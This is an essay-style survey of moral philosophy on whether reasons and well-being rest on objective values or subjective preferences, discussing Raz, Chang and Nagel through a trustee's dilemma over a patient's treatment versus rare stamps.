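# Objective values and subjective preferences as the basis of moral claims: Raz, Nagel, Singer and their critics

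## What it means for a reason to be objective

Some moral philosophers hold that people have reason to do what is good or worthwhile, whatever anyone wants. Others hold that reasons, or at least what is good for a person, depend on what people want. The philosophers Joseph Raz, Thomas Nagel and Peter Singer all came to defend reasons that do not depend on anyone's desires, though they reached this view separately and mean rather different things by it. The dispute matters most when one person acts on another's behalf, as parents, doctors and officials do.

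A trustee holds money for the benefit of Tom, who has a painful illness that doctors can treat. There is enough to pay for either the treatment or some rare stamps, and Tom tells the trustee to buy the stamps. Most people will grant that Tom's wish and his pain both bear on what the trustee has reason to do, but they disagree about why. One trustee might refuse on the ground that pain is bad even if Tom says otherwise. Another might buy the stamps because Tom wants them and, in his view, Tom's good consists only in getting what he wants. A third might think the stamps a foolish purchase but buy them anyway because the choice is Tom's to make.

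### The basic terms

A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action or attitude, whether or not it moves anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) contrasts it with a motivating reason, which is a reason for which someone acts. If the trustee buys the stamps because the dealer has promised him a commission, the commission is his motivating reason, but it doesn't count in favour of the purchase. Normative reasons can conflict, and some outweigh others. The trustee may have a reason to buy the stamps because they would delight Tom, and a stronger reason not to because Tom's illness would go untreated. The claim that Tom's pain gives the trustee a reason therefore doesn't settle what the trustee ought to do, all things considered.

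A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) uses this comparison to distinguish preferring from desiring. Tom may desire both stamps and an end to his pain, but he prefers whichever he ranks higher. Where the comparison doesn't matter, "desire" and "want" will do as well. An informed preference is what a person would prefer if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned without error. The philosopher Richard Arneson, quoted in the same entry, adds that the person should deliberate thoroughly and calmly. The entry also notes that there is no easy way to work out Tom's fully considered preferences from his present preferences and circumstances.

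Well-being is how well a life goes for the person who lives it, which is a separate question from whether that person acts morally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a donation to charity, which may be morally good and good for those who receive the money, but leaves open whether it is good for the giver. If Tom gave up his treatment so that a sicker patient could have it, people might admire him without thinking that his own life went better for it. Theories of well-being usually fall into three families. Hedonists hold that well-being consists in pleasure and the absence of pain, and desire theorists hold that it consists in getting what one wants. Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship or knowledge, benefit a person for reasons other than the pleasure they bring or the desires they satisfy.

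A moral claim is a demand that other people have a duty to meet or at least to weigh. There can be a reason to do something for someone who has no claim to it. The trustee may have a reason to send Tom a book he would enjoy, but Tom could not complain if no book arrived, as he could if the trustee spent the money on himself. Tom's instruction about the stamps is plausibly also a claim, and much of the difficulty of the case is in deciding whether the trustee has to obey it or only take it into account.

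### Three contrasts under one word

When philosophers say that a reason is objective, they may have any of three contrasts in mind.

Value-based and preference-based accounts differ over what gives a reason its force. On a value-based account, reasons come from what is good or worthwhile about an action or its object, not from the agent's wanting it. On a preference-based account, a person's reasons, or their good, depend on what they want or would want. In the simplest desire-based version, a fact is a reason for someone to act when it helps explain why the act would achieve something they desire. In the simplest value-based version, it is a reason when it helps explain why the act would achieve something valuable.

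Both sides can say that reasons are facts, so insisting on this does not separate them. Lillehammer, in *Facts, ends, and normative reasons*, shows how easily claims about desires can be restated as claims about facts. If Tom wants the stamps, it is a fact that he wants them, and if he would stop wanting them once he knew more, that is a fact too. The two sides differ in the order of explanation. One says the stamps are worth buying because Tom wants them, and the other says Tom wants them because he sees something in them that is worth having.

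Preferences can enter a theory in two places. A philosopher may say that a want directly gives a reason to the person who has it. Or she may say that everyone has reason to promote well-being, and that well-being consists in people getting what they prefer. On the second view, a trustee would act for the sake of Tom's good, as a value-based trustee would, but Tom's preferences would determine what that good is. Both positions count as preference-based here. They need separate arguments, and an objection that defeats one may not defeat the other.

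The contrast between agent-neutral and agent-relative reasons is about who has the reason. One can state an agent-neutral reason without referring back to the person who has it, and so it is a reason for everyone. The statement of an agent-relative reason does refer back to that person, as with a reason to help one's own child. Nagel gave the distinction a formal shape, and two principles in his style show how it works:

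- For any person *p* and any act *A*, if *A* will relieve someone's pain, then *p* has reason to promote *A*.
- For any person *p* and any act *A*, if *A* will relieve the pain of *p*'s child, then *p* has reason to promote *A*.

Only the principle about children has *p* in its "if" clause, which makes it agent-relative. Both principles apply to everyone, so a principle can be universal without being neutral. Egoism is the standard example, since it requires each person to promote their own welfare.

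In 1970 Nagel used "objective" and "subjective" for what is now called the distinction between agent-neutral and agent-relative reasons, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* entry on the neutral and the relative. Derek Parfit introduced the newer terms in 1984, and Nagel adopted them in 1986. Usage has never quite settled. Rønnow-Rasmussen (2009), in *Normative Reasons and the Agent-neutral/Relative Dichotomy*, notes that Nagel applies the distinction to values, reasons and principles, while Parfit applies it to moral theories.

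The remaining contrast concerns what makes a claim about reasons true. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone believes or wants. Some opponents say that the truth of moral claims depends in some way on attitudes, perhaps on what people would endorse after reflection. Others deny that moral claims describe anything. This contrast is different from the one between value and preference. Suppose a philosopher holds that Tom's wish gives the trustee a reason to buy the stamps, and that it would do so even if everyone, including Tom, rejected the principle behind it. On her view, the reason depends on Tom's attitude, but the principle is true whatever anyone's attitudes are.

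Many writers also call a reason "objective" when it is a fact and "subjective" when the agent merely believes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Judith Thomson in which, by a coincidence nobody could foresee, flipping your light switch will cause a flash next door that badly burns your neighbour. That fact counts against flipping the switch, even though you don't know it. Similarly, if the only available batch of Tom's medicine were contaminated and the trustee couldn't know, there would be an objective reason against buying it. This usage bears on none of these disputes, because a defender of preferences can accept such reasons as readily as a defender of values.

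The contrasts cross. Tom's case supplies an example for each combination of the value question with the question of who has the reason:

| | Agent-neutral | Agent-relative |
|---|---|---|
| **Value-based** | Treatment would end severe pain, which is bad whoever feels it, so anyone able to help has a reason to. | Tom is her son and that bond is worth honouring, so Tom's mother has a reason to pay that strangers lack. |
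| **Preference-based** | Tom prefers the stamps and it is good that people get what they prefer, so anyone able to supply them has a reason to. | Tom wants the stamps, so he has a reason to buy them. A stranger who does not care about Tom's wants has none. |

The preference-based neutral cell and the value-based relative cell may surprise a newcomer. Preference utilitarianism belongs in the first, because it judges actions by how far they satisfy preferences overall, no matter whose, and so gives everyone the same aim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a person's biological needs as another example of the second. If Tom has a reason to accept treatment because it would meet his own bodily needs, the statement of that reason refers back to Tom, but he may not care about those needs at all.

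Both realists and their opponents can accept agent-relative or agent-neutral reasons. An egoist may hold that egoism, an agent-relative principle, is binding on everyone and that anyone who fails to see its truth is irrational. Someone else may hold that severe pain gives everyone a reason to relieve it, which is an agent-neutral reason, but explain this truth by what human beings would accept on reflection, given how they are constituted.

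Raz, Nagel and Singer each draw the contrast between objective and subjective differently. For Raz, the central contrast is between value and preference as the source of reasons. For Nagel, it is between reasons that belong to one person and reasons that anyone can recognise and share. For Singer, who defended a preference-based ethics for most of his career, it is between moral truths that hold whatever anyone wants and moral judgements that rest on attitudes. A reader could therefore agree with Nagel that one person's pain gives strangers a reason to help, yet doubt that any moral claim is true regardless of what people want, as Singer now thinks some are.

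### Source, evidence and authority

This leaves open how the trustee should treat Tom's wish. A preference can matter in three ways, and Tom's instruction might matter in one or more of them.

A preference may be a *source* of value, so that buying the stamps is good because Tom wants them. If he had wanted coins instead, buying coins would have been good. Desire theories of well-being give preferences this role. Some count only informed preferences, on the grounds that a wish based on ignorance is a poor guide to a person's good. Suppose Tom would want the treatment if he were fully informed, but does not want it now, so treating him would satisfy no desire he has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that anyone who says the treatment still benefits him holds an objective list theory, not a desire theory, and is using hypothetical desires to find out what belongs on the list.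 It grants that a philosopher might instead say that the hypothetical desire makes the treatment good, in which case the informed preference is still a source of value even though Tom does not have it.

Tom's wish may also be evidence of what is good for him. He knows first-hand what his collection has meant to him and how bad the pain is, and the trustee does not. In *Preferences in Welfare Economics*, Daniel Hausman (2012) defends economists' reliance on preferences on the same ground, arguing that satisfying a preference does not constitute well-being but can indicate it. Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, argues that Hausman's account needs three assumptions: that people have true beliefs about their options, that they are competent judges of what is good for them, and that their choices aim at their own good. Each can fail in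 Tom's case. He may falsely believe that the treatment does not work, or months of pain may have impaired his judgement. He may also want the stamps for a nephew, in which case his choice is much better evidence of his generosity than of his well-being.

Hausman relies on platitudes, such as that illness makes people worse off, to tell when the assumptions hold. Hersch replies that such platitudes also support other measures, including life satisfaction surveys and life expectancy figures, and that Hausman does not say whether to follow these measures or people's choices when they conflict. The trustee faces the same problem on a small scale when Tom's instruction conflicts with the doctor's report.

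Finally, the wish may carry *authority*, meaning that it settles who decides even if it neither makes the stamps good for Tom nor shows that they are. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1986) asks why anyone should respect a choice that seems to be against the chooser's interests. A popular answer, which he calls the evidentiary view, is that people generally know their own interests best. Dworkin finds this far from compelling, because we also let competent adults do what they themselves think is bad for them, such as smoking when they wish they did not smoke, or refusing treatment they know they need so that others can have it. He prefers to ground the right to choose in integrity, by which he means the capacity to shape a life around one's own values. For that reason, a patient may choose to die rather than lose his legs, even if everyone around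 him thinks he is wrong.

How the trustee should respond to new information depends on the role he gives Tom's preferences. Suppose he learns that Tom asked for the stamps because he wrongly believed his illness was incurable. If Tom's actual preferences make things good for him, the stamps are still good for him as long as he wants them. If only informed preferences count, the stamps may never have been good for him. If Tom's wish was evidence of what is good for him, it is now much weaker evidence. If the wish had authority, the obvious course is to tell Tom the truth and ask him again.

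Preferences can also lose one of these roles without losing the others. Dworkin holds that a person with serious dementia no longer has the right to decide against his own interests but keeps the right to have others decide in his best interests, which his preferences may still help to determine. Conversely, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one can consistently hold that some things are good for people who do not want them and still forbid all paternalism, that is, interference with people for their own good. A trustee who held this view would buy the stamps, but with regret. A trustee who thought that Tom's good consisted entirely in his informed preferences, and who gave Tom's spoken instructions no authority of their own, could pay for the treatment over Tom's protests and say that he was only giving Tom what he would have wanted.

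## Raz on reasons that come from value

Joseph Raz, who taught legal and moral philosophy at Oxford and Columbia, held that all reasons for action "depend exclusively on values" (quoted in Heuer 2023, *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*). On this view, if Tom has a reason to buy rare stamps, there is something good about owning or collecting them, and his wanting them isn't a further reason. Many people find this odd, since "because I want to" seems a good answer when someone asks why you are doing something. Raz's argument against counting wants as reasons starts from what wanting involves.

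### Why wants rest on reasons

Raz says in *Reasons* that anyone who acts with a purpose acts for what they take to be a reason. They may be wrong about the facts, or about whether the facts favour the action, but they see some point in what they are doing. He excludes doodling and absent-minded head-scratching, which are intentional but have no purpose. A driver who brakes and turns the wheel without thinking doesn't need a separate purpose for each movement, because they all serve the purpose of the journey.

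Raz extends this idea from acting to wanting in *Engaging Reason*, his 1999 essay collection. Chang's *Can Desires Provide Reasons for Action?* reconstructs his argument in two steps.

Raz's first claim is that any want that could justify an action involves a belief that its object is good in some way. He separates such wants from urges, which come over us whether or not we see anything good in them. A man might turn on every radio he passes, though he doesn't want to hear music or the news and sees nothing good about a radio being on. The sight of a radio makes him reach for the switch. That may explain his behaviour, but it gives him no reason for it. In Raz's view, ordinary wants need not feel any particular way, but they depend on our seeing something good in their objects. If Tom wants some stamps for their rarity and then learns that they are forgeries, he will normally stop wanting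 them. Raz thinks we cannot want something we see no reason to want, just as we cannot believe something we take to be untrue.

Raz next argues that a want based on reasons adds nothing to those reasons. Suppose Tom tells the trustee that the stamps are beautiful and would complete a set he has been building for years. If the trustee listed Tom's wanting the stamps as a third reason, he would be counting the beauty and the completed set twice. Raz says that treating the want as an extra reason "requires too much by way of mental gymnastics".

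Believing that something is good doesn't make it so, which leaves a gap between the two steps. Chang fills it on Raz's behalf by arguing that it would be odd if people could have wants with no reasons behind them but could never, however rational they were, recognise that one of their own wants was like this. But Raz needs only the claim that a want can't supply a reason when the good the person believed in isn't there, not the claim that every want has a good reason behind it. Tom is wrong about the forgeries, and if rarity was all he saw in them, wanting them gives him no reason to buy them. A sceptic could still hold that every belief that something is good is false and that nobody has any reasons at all.

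Raz also argues from conflicts between things that people want for their own sake. He thinks that if wants were the source of reasons, someone with two such conflicting wants could only wait to see which one they acted on. Chang replies that the person could ask which thing they want more, and that this may differ from what they end up doing. She also points out that on many theories reasons run out at some point. Since Raz thinks they often do, this argument seems to me the weaker of the two.

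Raz (2008), in *Reason, Reasons and Normativity*, denies that our rational faculties create reasons, just as he denies that wants do. Our power of reasoning can malfunction, so there must be standards, independent of what it produces, by which it succeeds or fails. He describes this power as a general capacity to recognise reasons and respond to them, whereas hunger leads people to do what they have reason to do only where food is concerned.

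### What the will does when reasons leave a choice

If reasons come from what is good, there will usually be too many of them to determine exactly what we should do. *Beyond ‘Rationalism’* (Bridges, 2023) describes two conceptions of agency that Raz contrasts. On what he calls the rationalist conception, an agent typically acts as she does because she thinks the strongest reasons support that action. Raz thinks that people are seldom in that position, since they usually face several options with good reasons for each, and none has stronger support than all the others. He prefers what he calls the classical conception, on which reasons show which options are eligible, meaning worth choosing, and the will picks one of them. By "the will" he means the ability to choose and to perform intentional actions.

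A graduate could become a surgeon or a cellist. Surgery would let her save lives and master a difficult skill, while music would let her spend her life on works she loves and play them for other people. After thinking hard, she can't say that either career is better. That doesn't mean they are equally good. If they were, a slightly higher salary for surgeons ought to settle the matter, but it may well leave her just as undecided. Two options are incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good.

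A rationalist will object that her choice must then be a mystery even to her, more like something that happens to her than something she does. Raz replies that if she chooses the cello, she does so for a reason, namely what is good about a life in music. Her reasons don't explain why she chose it over surgery, and her will plays a part in that choice. She may have an attachment to music that reason permits but doesn't require, which Raz calls a want in the "thick" sense. He admits that philosophers still have much to explain about how the will works.

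So wants do matter in Raz's theory. The graduate's attachment can settle which career she takes up only because both were already worth choosing, and it couldn't make a career of turning on radios worth choosing.

Bridges accepts that reasons often leave several options open but thinks Raz doesn't need the will to explain which one the agent takes. If I drive into town to get a haircut, the haircut explains why I drove. There may also be an answer to why I didn't take the train, but my first explanation isn't defective without it. Raz assumes that a complete explanation of an action must include why the agent did that and not something else. If Bridges is right to drop this assumption, Raz can do without a separate account of the will and keep his view of where reasons come from.

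### Well-being as success in worthwhile goals

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz holds that a person's well-being consists largely in success in worthwhile goals that they have made their own. This fits his account of wanting. If people pursue goals for the good they see in them, they want that good to be real as well as to reach the goal. Suppose a woman spends twenty years raising money for a children's hospital that, unknown to her, was never built. She may have met her fundraising target every year, but she wanted to help sick children, and she would be horrified to learn the truth. It would be strange to say that those years had gone well for her because she hit her targets.

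Raz also holds that the goal must be the person's own. A trustee can't improve Tom's life much by simply supplying him with good things, such as music and learning. Tom has to care about them and take them up. Preferences therefore matter more in Raz's account than in a simple objective list theory. What Tom cares about helps determine which goods can make his life go well, though it doesn't determine whether they are good.

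### How values can depend on practices

In *The Practice of Value*, lectures that appeared as a book in 2003, Raz (2001) argues that many values came into existence at some point in history, even though they don't come from what people want. Opera didn't exist until people began to compose, perform and listen to it, and Raz thinks the particular excellence of a good opera didn't exist until then either. He finds it hard to believe that when Haydn transformed the string quartet, he discovered a form of excellence that already existed.

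Raz states this as two theses. The *special* thesis is that some values exist only if there are, or once were, social practices that sustain them. The *general* thesis is that, with some exceptions, all values depend on social practices, either in this way or because they depend on other values that do. A practice sustains a value when people behave roughly as they would if they were aware of the value, and do so because they believe behaving this way is worthwhile. They needn't understand the value well, and may even mistake it for something else.

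Raz exempts four kinds of value from the special thesis: the simple pleasures of the senses, the beauty of nature, the value of people themselves, and many values, like freedom, whose point is to make other good things possible. People can be free without anyone having the idea of freedom. But Raz thinks the values around which people build their lives depend on practices, directly or indirectly. Being a doctor or a teacher can give meaning to someone's life in a way that merely not being a murderer can't.

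In defending the objectivity of value, Raz denies that its dependence on social practices makes it relative to a society. Once a value exists, it bears on everyone, and it can outlast the practice that gave rise to it. We can still see what is good about Greek tragedies, though the people who first staged them are long dead. Raz also denies that a practice makes something good because people approve of it. Some goods do work this way, as when flowers make a suitable birthday present partly because people think they do, but nobody thinks that other people's admiration makes lilies beautiful. A practice may also sustain things that are bad or worthless, whatever its participants believe. For example, the practices that made close friendship possible also allowed new kinds of betrayal.

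A more serious worry is that opera's excellence would not exist if nobody had ever thought such performances worthwhile, so it depends on people's attitudes, even if not on any one person's. I think a comparison with chess helps. There were no good chess moves before people invented the game, but a player who thinks he has made a good move may be wrong, and so may a whole club that agrees with him. In the same way, people had to create opera before any opera could be good, but their opinion of a particular opera doesn't make it good.

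The comparison with chess is limited, because chess has rules that settle what counts as winning. When someone asks why opera is worth having at all, Raz points, for example, to how it combines music, words and acting to heighten central human experiences. If they ask why that is good, he can offer only further evaluative claims, since he thinks nobody can explain values in value-free terms. He says we should decide by argument which practices sustain real goods, using all the concepts and information we have. But we got most of those concepts from our own society, and a society with bad enough practices might lack the concepts to see what was wrong with them. Raz grants that we may be blind in this way, but replies that this is true on any view. This seems a fair reply about what we can know, but it doesn't explain what makes such a society mistaken.

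Stamp collecting couldn't have been worthwhile before there were stamps, but it doesn't become worthwhile when Tom takes it up or stop being so when he gets bored. A reader who dislikes the idea that values come into existence could hold that they are eternal and that practices only give people access to them. Raz thinks this alternative fits badly with how we think about art and friendship, but his argument about individual wants wouldn't have to change if it were true.

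### Chang's hybrid view

Chang thinks that Raz has left out a large class of wants. Walking down the pavement, she sometimes wants to turn a cartwheel; the idea appeals to her, though she doesn't believe there is any reason to do it. In her other examples, a diabetic is attracted to a chocolate cake even though he knows that he dislikes the taste and that one bite would put him into a fatal coma, and a small child wants mashed carrots but is too young to have the concept of a reason. Chang calls these wants *affective desires*, meaning that they consist in an attraction to something and need not involve any belief about its value. She denies that they are urges, because they are attitudes towards an object and because it makes sense to ask what reason someone has for them, as it does not with hunger.

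If there are such desires, Raz's charge of double-counting doesn't apply to them, because there may be no earlier reason to count twice. To show that they can provide reasons, Chang imagines an ass that stands between two identical bales of hay and feels like eating the left one. If the ass turned right, we would want to know why, because it had a reason to go left and none to go right. Someone might object that its reason is that it would enjoy the left bale more. Chang answers that since the bales are the same, any extra enjoyment could only consist in the ass's feeling like eating that one.

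Chang then extends the point to cases where the options differ. If I feel like Chinese food tonight, that seems to be a reason to have it even if the Italian restaurant is better in other ways. A person might have more value-based reason to become a doctor and yet, because philosophy attracts her, have most reason overall to become a philosopher. Chang therefore holds a hybrid view, on which some reasons come from value and others from wants.

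Raz concedes a point that helps Chang. If someone offers me a pear or a banana, either would be fine, and I want the banana, he says it would be irrational to take the pear. In such cases wants function as reasons, though "very peculiar reasons". Chang points out that Raz can't easily explain this. On his account, wanting the banana is believing that there is good reason to take it, but I believe the same about the pear. Something beyond that belief must favour the banana, and the obvious candidate is that it attracts me.

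Defenders of Raz have better replies to some of these cases than to others. For careers, they can borrow an idea from T. M. Scanlon, who treats an attraction as a condition of having a reason. The reason to pursue philosophy is that it is a worthwhile way to spend a life, but this is a good reason for me only if philosophy appeals to me. Someone bored by it will probably do it badly and get little out of it. Choices between identical things need a different reply. Russell, in his review of *Reason and Value*, the 2004 collection on Raz's work that includes Chang's essay, imagines taking one can of soup from a row of identical cans. Asked why he chose that one, he would naturally say that he had no reason and just felt like it. We would expect this answer on the classical conception, which leaves such choices to the will. Russell nonetheless sides with Chang about meals and careers.

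The banana case is harder. Raz says that people who want one thing and take the other usually show something like self-hatred or pathological self-doubt, and Chang asks how they can be irrational if they had no reason to do otherwise. I think the best answer is that people can be irrational by being at odds with themselves. Scanlon similarly thinks that a decision can make some actions irrational without creating new reasons. If that is right, a person who wants the banana but takes the pear can be irrational because she fails to act on her own settled want, even if that want was not a reason.

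I think Chang is right that not every want that is properly ours involves a belief in value, and the child with the carrots is difficult to explain in any other way. I am less sure how much this helps a preference-based account of reasons. In her most convincing cases, all the options are already acceptable. It is hard to believe that the diabetic has even a slight reason to eat a cake that he would dislike and that would kill him. Chang also doesn't think wants always count. What I feel like doing is irrelevant if I have to choose between saving one drowning stranger and two, and on her view facts outside the agent determine when a want is relevant. That puts her closer to Raz than to someone who thinks all reasons come from wants.

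### Too many reasons, and choices without any

Ulrike Heuer raises a different problem in the same collection, as Russell reports. Suppose everything valuable gives us a reason, we ought to act on every reason unless other reasons outweigh it, and acting rationally requires us to consider everything we ought to do in this sense. Then nobody could act rationally, because there are far more good books and worthy causes than anyone could consider. Heuer responds by denying that every reason implies an "ought". Russell would rather deny that we have to consider every reason, since we can be justified in ignoring most of them. Raz could accept either solution, but Heuer's suits him better, because if reasons often only make an option eligible, I do nothing wrong by leaving a good novel unread.

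Harry Frankfurt makes a deeper objection, denying that choosing requires reasons at all. He describes a man who is irritated with a friend and leaves him off the guest list for a party. The man fully identifies with his irritation, and it never occurs to him to ask whether he has a reason. Russell replies for Raz that a reason needn't cross someone's mind for him to act on it, as long as he is disposed to respond to reasons as he sees them. We could test this by telling the man that somebody else made the remark that annoyed him. If he then invites his friend, he was responding to what he took to be a reason. If he doesn't care and sees no other reason to leave his friend out, Raz can say his irritation has become more like an urge. Russell thinks Frankfurt needs a case of this second kind, but agrees with him that people can act intelligibly without seeing any good in what they do, as they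 sometimes do out of jealousy or hatred.

### What the trustee has reason to do

Raz did not write about Tom, but his view fairly clearly implies that the trustee has a strong reason to pay for the treatment, because it would end Tom's pain and let him get on with his life. That reason remains even though Tom says he doesn't want the treatment. It also doesn't depend on any social practice, if pain is like the simple pleasures that Raz exempts.

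Tom's desire for the stamps does not by itself give the trustee a reason to buy them. But suppose Tom has been a serious collector for thirty years. Collecting is a worthwhile pursuit, Tom has made it his own, and the success of his collection now partly determines how well his life goes. The trustee therefore has a reason to buy the stamps for Tom that he wouldn't have for a patient with no interest in them. If Tom had taken up coins instead, the trustee would have had a reason to buy coins.

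This differs from the view that Tom's preference makes the stamps good for him, though the two can look alike. An analogy that Russell uses to explain Scanlon's view of decisions shows the difference. Several people are drowning along a beach, and I have time to save only the nearest. Where I am standing affects whom I have most reason to save, but it doesn't make that person worth saving. In the same way, Tom's choice of hobby affects which worthwhile things can make his life go better, but it doesn't make them worthwhile. If he had devoted himself to switching on radios for no reason, his devotion wouldn't give the trustee a reason to buy him more radios, though the distress he would feel without them might.

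In the case as described, there is stronger reason to spend the money on treatment, partly because severe pain will probably stop Tom from enjoying his collection. If the illness were mild and the stamps would complete his life's work, the two options might be incommensurable, and Tom's wish could then properly decide between them. Whether the trustee may insist on treatment when Tom refuses it is a separate question, since Raz also cares a great deal about autonomy.

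## Nagel on reasons anyone can recognise

Thomas Nagel, an American philosopher who taught at Princeton in the 1970s, starts by asking whether one person's reason can also be a reason for somebody else, whereas Raz asks what makes something worth wanting. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Nagel held that every genuine reason is a reason for everyone. Within a decade he had come to think that this was true of reasons to relieve pain, but not of most reasons people have for pursuing their own projects.

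### From prudence to altruism

Nagel divides desires into two kinds to answer the argument that, if only a desire can move people to act, someone has reason to help a stranger only when she already wants something that helping would achieve. Korsgaard (1993), in *The Reasons We Can Share*, describes an unmotivated desire as one that is simply caused in us, and a motivated desire as one for which we can give reasons. Thirst is unmotivated. A hiker has a motivated desire if she isn't thirsty at breakfast but fills a bottle because she will be thirsty by noon, on a ridge without streams. She wants to fill it only because she sees that she will need the water, and that also explains why she fills it. So Nagel can grant that a desire accompanies every such action while denying that the reason comes from the desire.

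This is close to Raz's claim that wants rest on reasons, but Nagel doesn't extend it to appetites. His argument relies only on the hiker's need at noon giving her a reason to act at breakfast, so it doesn't require a theory of what is valuable.

If reasons came only from present desires, a hiker who didn't care at breakfast about the rest of her day would have no reason to fill her water bottle, even if she knew that by noon she would badly wish she had. Nagel thinks that someone who reasoned like this would be cut off from her own future, treating it as less real than the present. At breakfast she can say "I will need water at noon", at noon "I need water now", and in the evening "I needed water at noon". All three sentences report the same fact. If that fact gives her a reason to act, it does so whenever she can act on it, including at breakfast.

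Most people have a standing desire for their own future comfort, and someone who thinks reasons depend on desires will say that the hiker has one too. Nagel would call this a motivated desire, which people have because they recognise that the future is theirs. Korsgaard adds that nobody needs to deliberate to form this desire.

Nagel then argues about other people much as he argued about other times. Piper illustrates the parallel in *Nagel's Internalism* with her own judgment "I need a laptop", which implies the impersonal judgment that Piper needs a laptop, together with the further premise that she is Piper. For Nagel, to judge that you have a reason is already to accept a justification for acting. If Piper accepts one when she thinks of herself as "I" but finds none when she thinks of herself impersonally, she has failed to see herself as one person among others who are equally real.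 Nagel calls this failure practical solipsism. To avoid it, she must regard her need as a reason for anyone to help her get a laptop, and other people's needs as reasons for her to help them.

When someone torments a stranger, the victim may ask, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" As Korsgaard explains Nagel's argument, the tormentor should see that he would resent being treated this way as well as dislike it. Resentment involves thinking that the other person has a reason to stop. Since the tormentor would be just somebody or other to that person, he must think that anybody's suffering can give a stranger a reason.

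### What Nagel withdrew

An egoist, who thinks each person has reason to promote only their own interests, can accept most of this and still resist the conclusion. He can describe the whole world impersonally, and say that Piper has reason to get a laptop and Tom has reason to get some stamps. These judgments don't motivate him until he adds that he is Tom. He hasn't denied that Piper is real, since he thinks her needs matter to what she should do just as his matter to what he should do. Nagel's argument requires the impersonal judgments to motivate the egoist before the egoist works out which person he is, and it isn't clear why they must.

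Piper argues in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that Nagel has to keep objective reasons, subjective reasons and mere desires distinct, or practical solipsism will look like a way of talking that people could avoid by rewording their principles. Powell holds in *Revisiting Nagel on Altruism* that any argument like Nagel's must fail.

Nagel weakened his position in stages. In his 1970 book he accepted agent-relative reasons only if they derived from agent-neutral ones. In a postscript he added later, which Korsgaard quotes, he claimed only that every agent-relative reason has an agent-neutral counterpart, and allowed that it may also have some force of its own. My happiness would then give everyone a reason to promote it, and might give me an additional one. By 1979 he had dropped the claim that there is always a counterpart. He described agent-relative judgments much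 as the egoist does, as committing a person to want something only once he applies them to himself.

Accounts differ over whose criticism changed Nagel's mind. *The Solipsism of Self-Interest*, a 2026 paper that tries to revive the 1970 argument, says he abandoned it because of a decisive criticism by Nicholas Sturgeon in 1974. Korsgaard points to Bernard Williams, who objected that utilitarianism leaves people too little room for the commitments that make their lives their own. Both accounts may be right, because Sturgeon attacked the argument and Williams gave a reason to doubt its conclusion. But in the postscript Nagel still thought the argument established something.

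### The detached standpoint

Nagel (1979) takes a less ambitious approach in *The Limits of Objectivity*, a series of lectures at Oxford, and develops it further in his 1986 book *The View from Nowhere*. He treats objectivity as a way of understanding things. We step back from our view of something and form a new view that includes ourselves and the old view among the things to be explained. Physics advanced this way when people stopped assuming that objects really are as they look. When we step back in ethics, we form a new set of values, and we may confirm some of our original reasons, reject others as mere appearances, and add some we had missed.

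If you have a headache, you will think you have a reason to take aspirin, and that anyone looking at your situation could see this. Seen from outside, this apparent reason may be an illusion, and perhaps nobody ever has reason to do anything. It may instead be real but agent-relative, so that each person has reason to relieve their own headaches. Or perhaps everyone has some reason to want your headache to stop.

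Nagel no longer claims that logic or the nature of the self forces us to choose the last of these. He thinks we should compare the possibilities and accept whichever seems most reasonable given everything else we are fairly sure of. He is a realist about reasons, but he denies that realism requires mysterious objects or properties. Doubts about whether evolution could have given us reliable beliefs about reasons are a separate matter.

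### Why pain is supposed to matter to everyone

Nagel begins with physical pain because it doesn't depend on a person's projects or ideals. He imagines patients in hospital with severe burns. One of them understands why he and his groaning neighbour each have a reason to take a painkiller for their own pain, but asks why the neighbour's pain should give *him* any reason to want the neighbour to get a painkiller. Nagel calls the question crazy, because the neighbour's pain is just as awful as the patient's own and its awfulness is the reason to want it relieved.

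The example allows three views of a burn patient's pain: it isn't bad at all, it is bad only for him, or it is simply bad. Nagel thinks we should accept the third unless someone can argue us out of it. The patient wants the pain to stop without deciding to or being trained to. If his pain were bad only for him, he would have a reason to take a painkiller, but there would be no reason, from an impersonal standpoint, for him to get it. Nagel finds this very peculiar. He thinks that to make it believable, someone would have to show that there can be no agent-neutral values, or that pain has a place in some cosmic order that makes it good or at least neutral.

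The resulting reasons can be demanding. Nagel says that an injured person with a single dose of painkiller should give it to an injured stranger whose pain is much worse.

Carlson (1990), in *Pain and the quantum leap to agent-neutral value*, objects that the facts about pain don't support this conclusion. People's pains may be equally awful, but that gives everyone a reason to want anyone's pain to stop only if the awfulness is agent-neutral, and Carlson thinks Nagel gives no reason to believe that it is. The word "awful" does leave a gap in the argument, because an egoist can agree that his neighbour's burns are just as awful for the neighbour as his own are for him. This means the neighbour has just as strong a reason to want relief, but it doesn't yet show what the egoist has reason to want.

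Nagel can reply that he never claimed to deduce one from the other. He says in the lectures that the evidence doesn't entail that burns are impersonally bad, and he admits to being handicapped by finding the claim self-evident. He can also ask the egoist why it should matter so much whose pain it is. The hiker's thirst will be awful for her at noon, and few people need further argument to accept that it gives her a reason at breakfast. The egoist will answer that the hiker at noon is the same person, whereas the neighbour is someone else. That is a real difference, but the egoist still has to explain why it should make another person's agony count for nothing.

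Carlson is right that equal awfulness doesn't prove that pain is bad and not merely bad for whoever feels it, and Nagel can fairly ask whether the alternative is any easier to believe. But placing the burden of proof on the other side won't persuade someone who doesn't find the badness of pain self-evident. Nagel needs positive evidence for his claim.

In *The View from Nowhere*, as Korsgaard quotes him, Nagel says that a pain can be "detached in thought from the fact that it is mine" and remain just as dreadful. *Nagelian arguments against egoism* (Rachels, 2002) examines several arguments along these lines, including one that my pain would seem bad to me even if I couldn't think about its relation to me. Rachels thinks that this argument and most of the others fail completely, but that an appeal to introspection has some force. When I am in pain, I seem to have a reason to end it that has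 nothing to do with its being mine.

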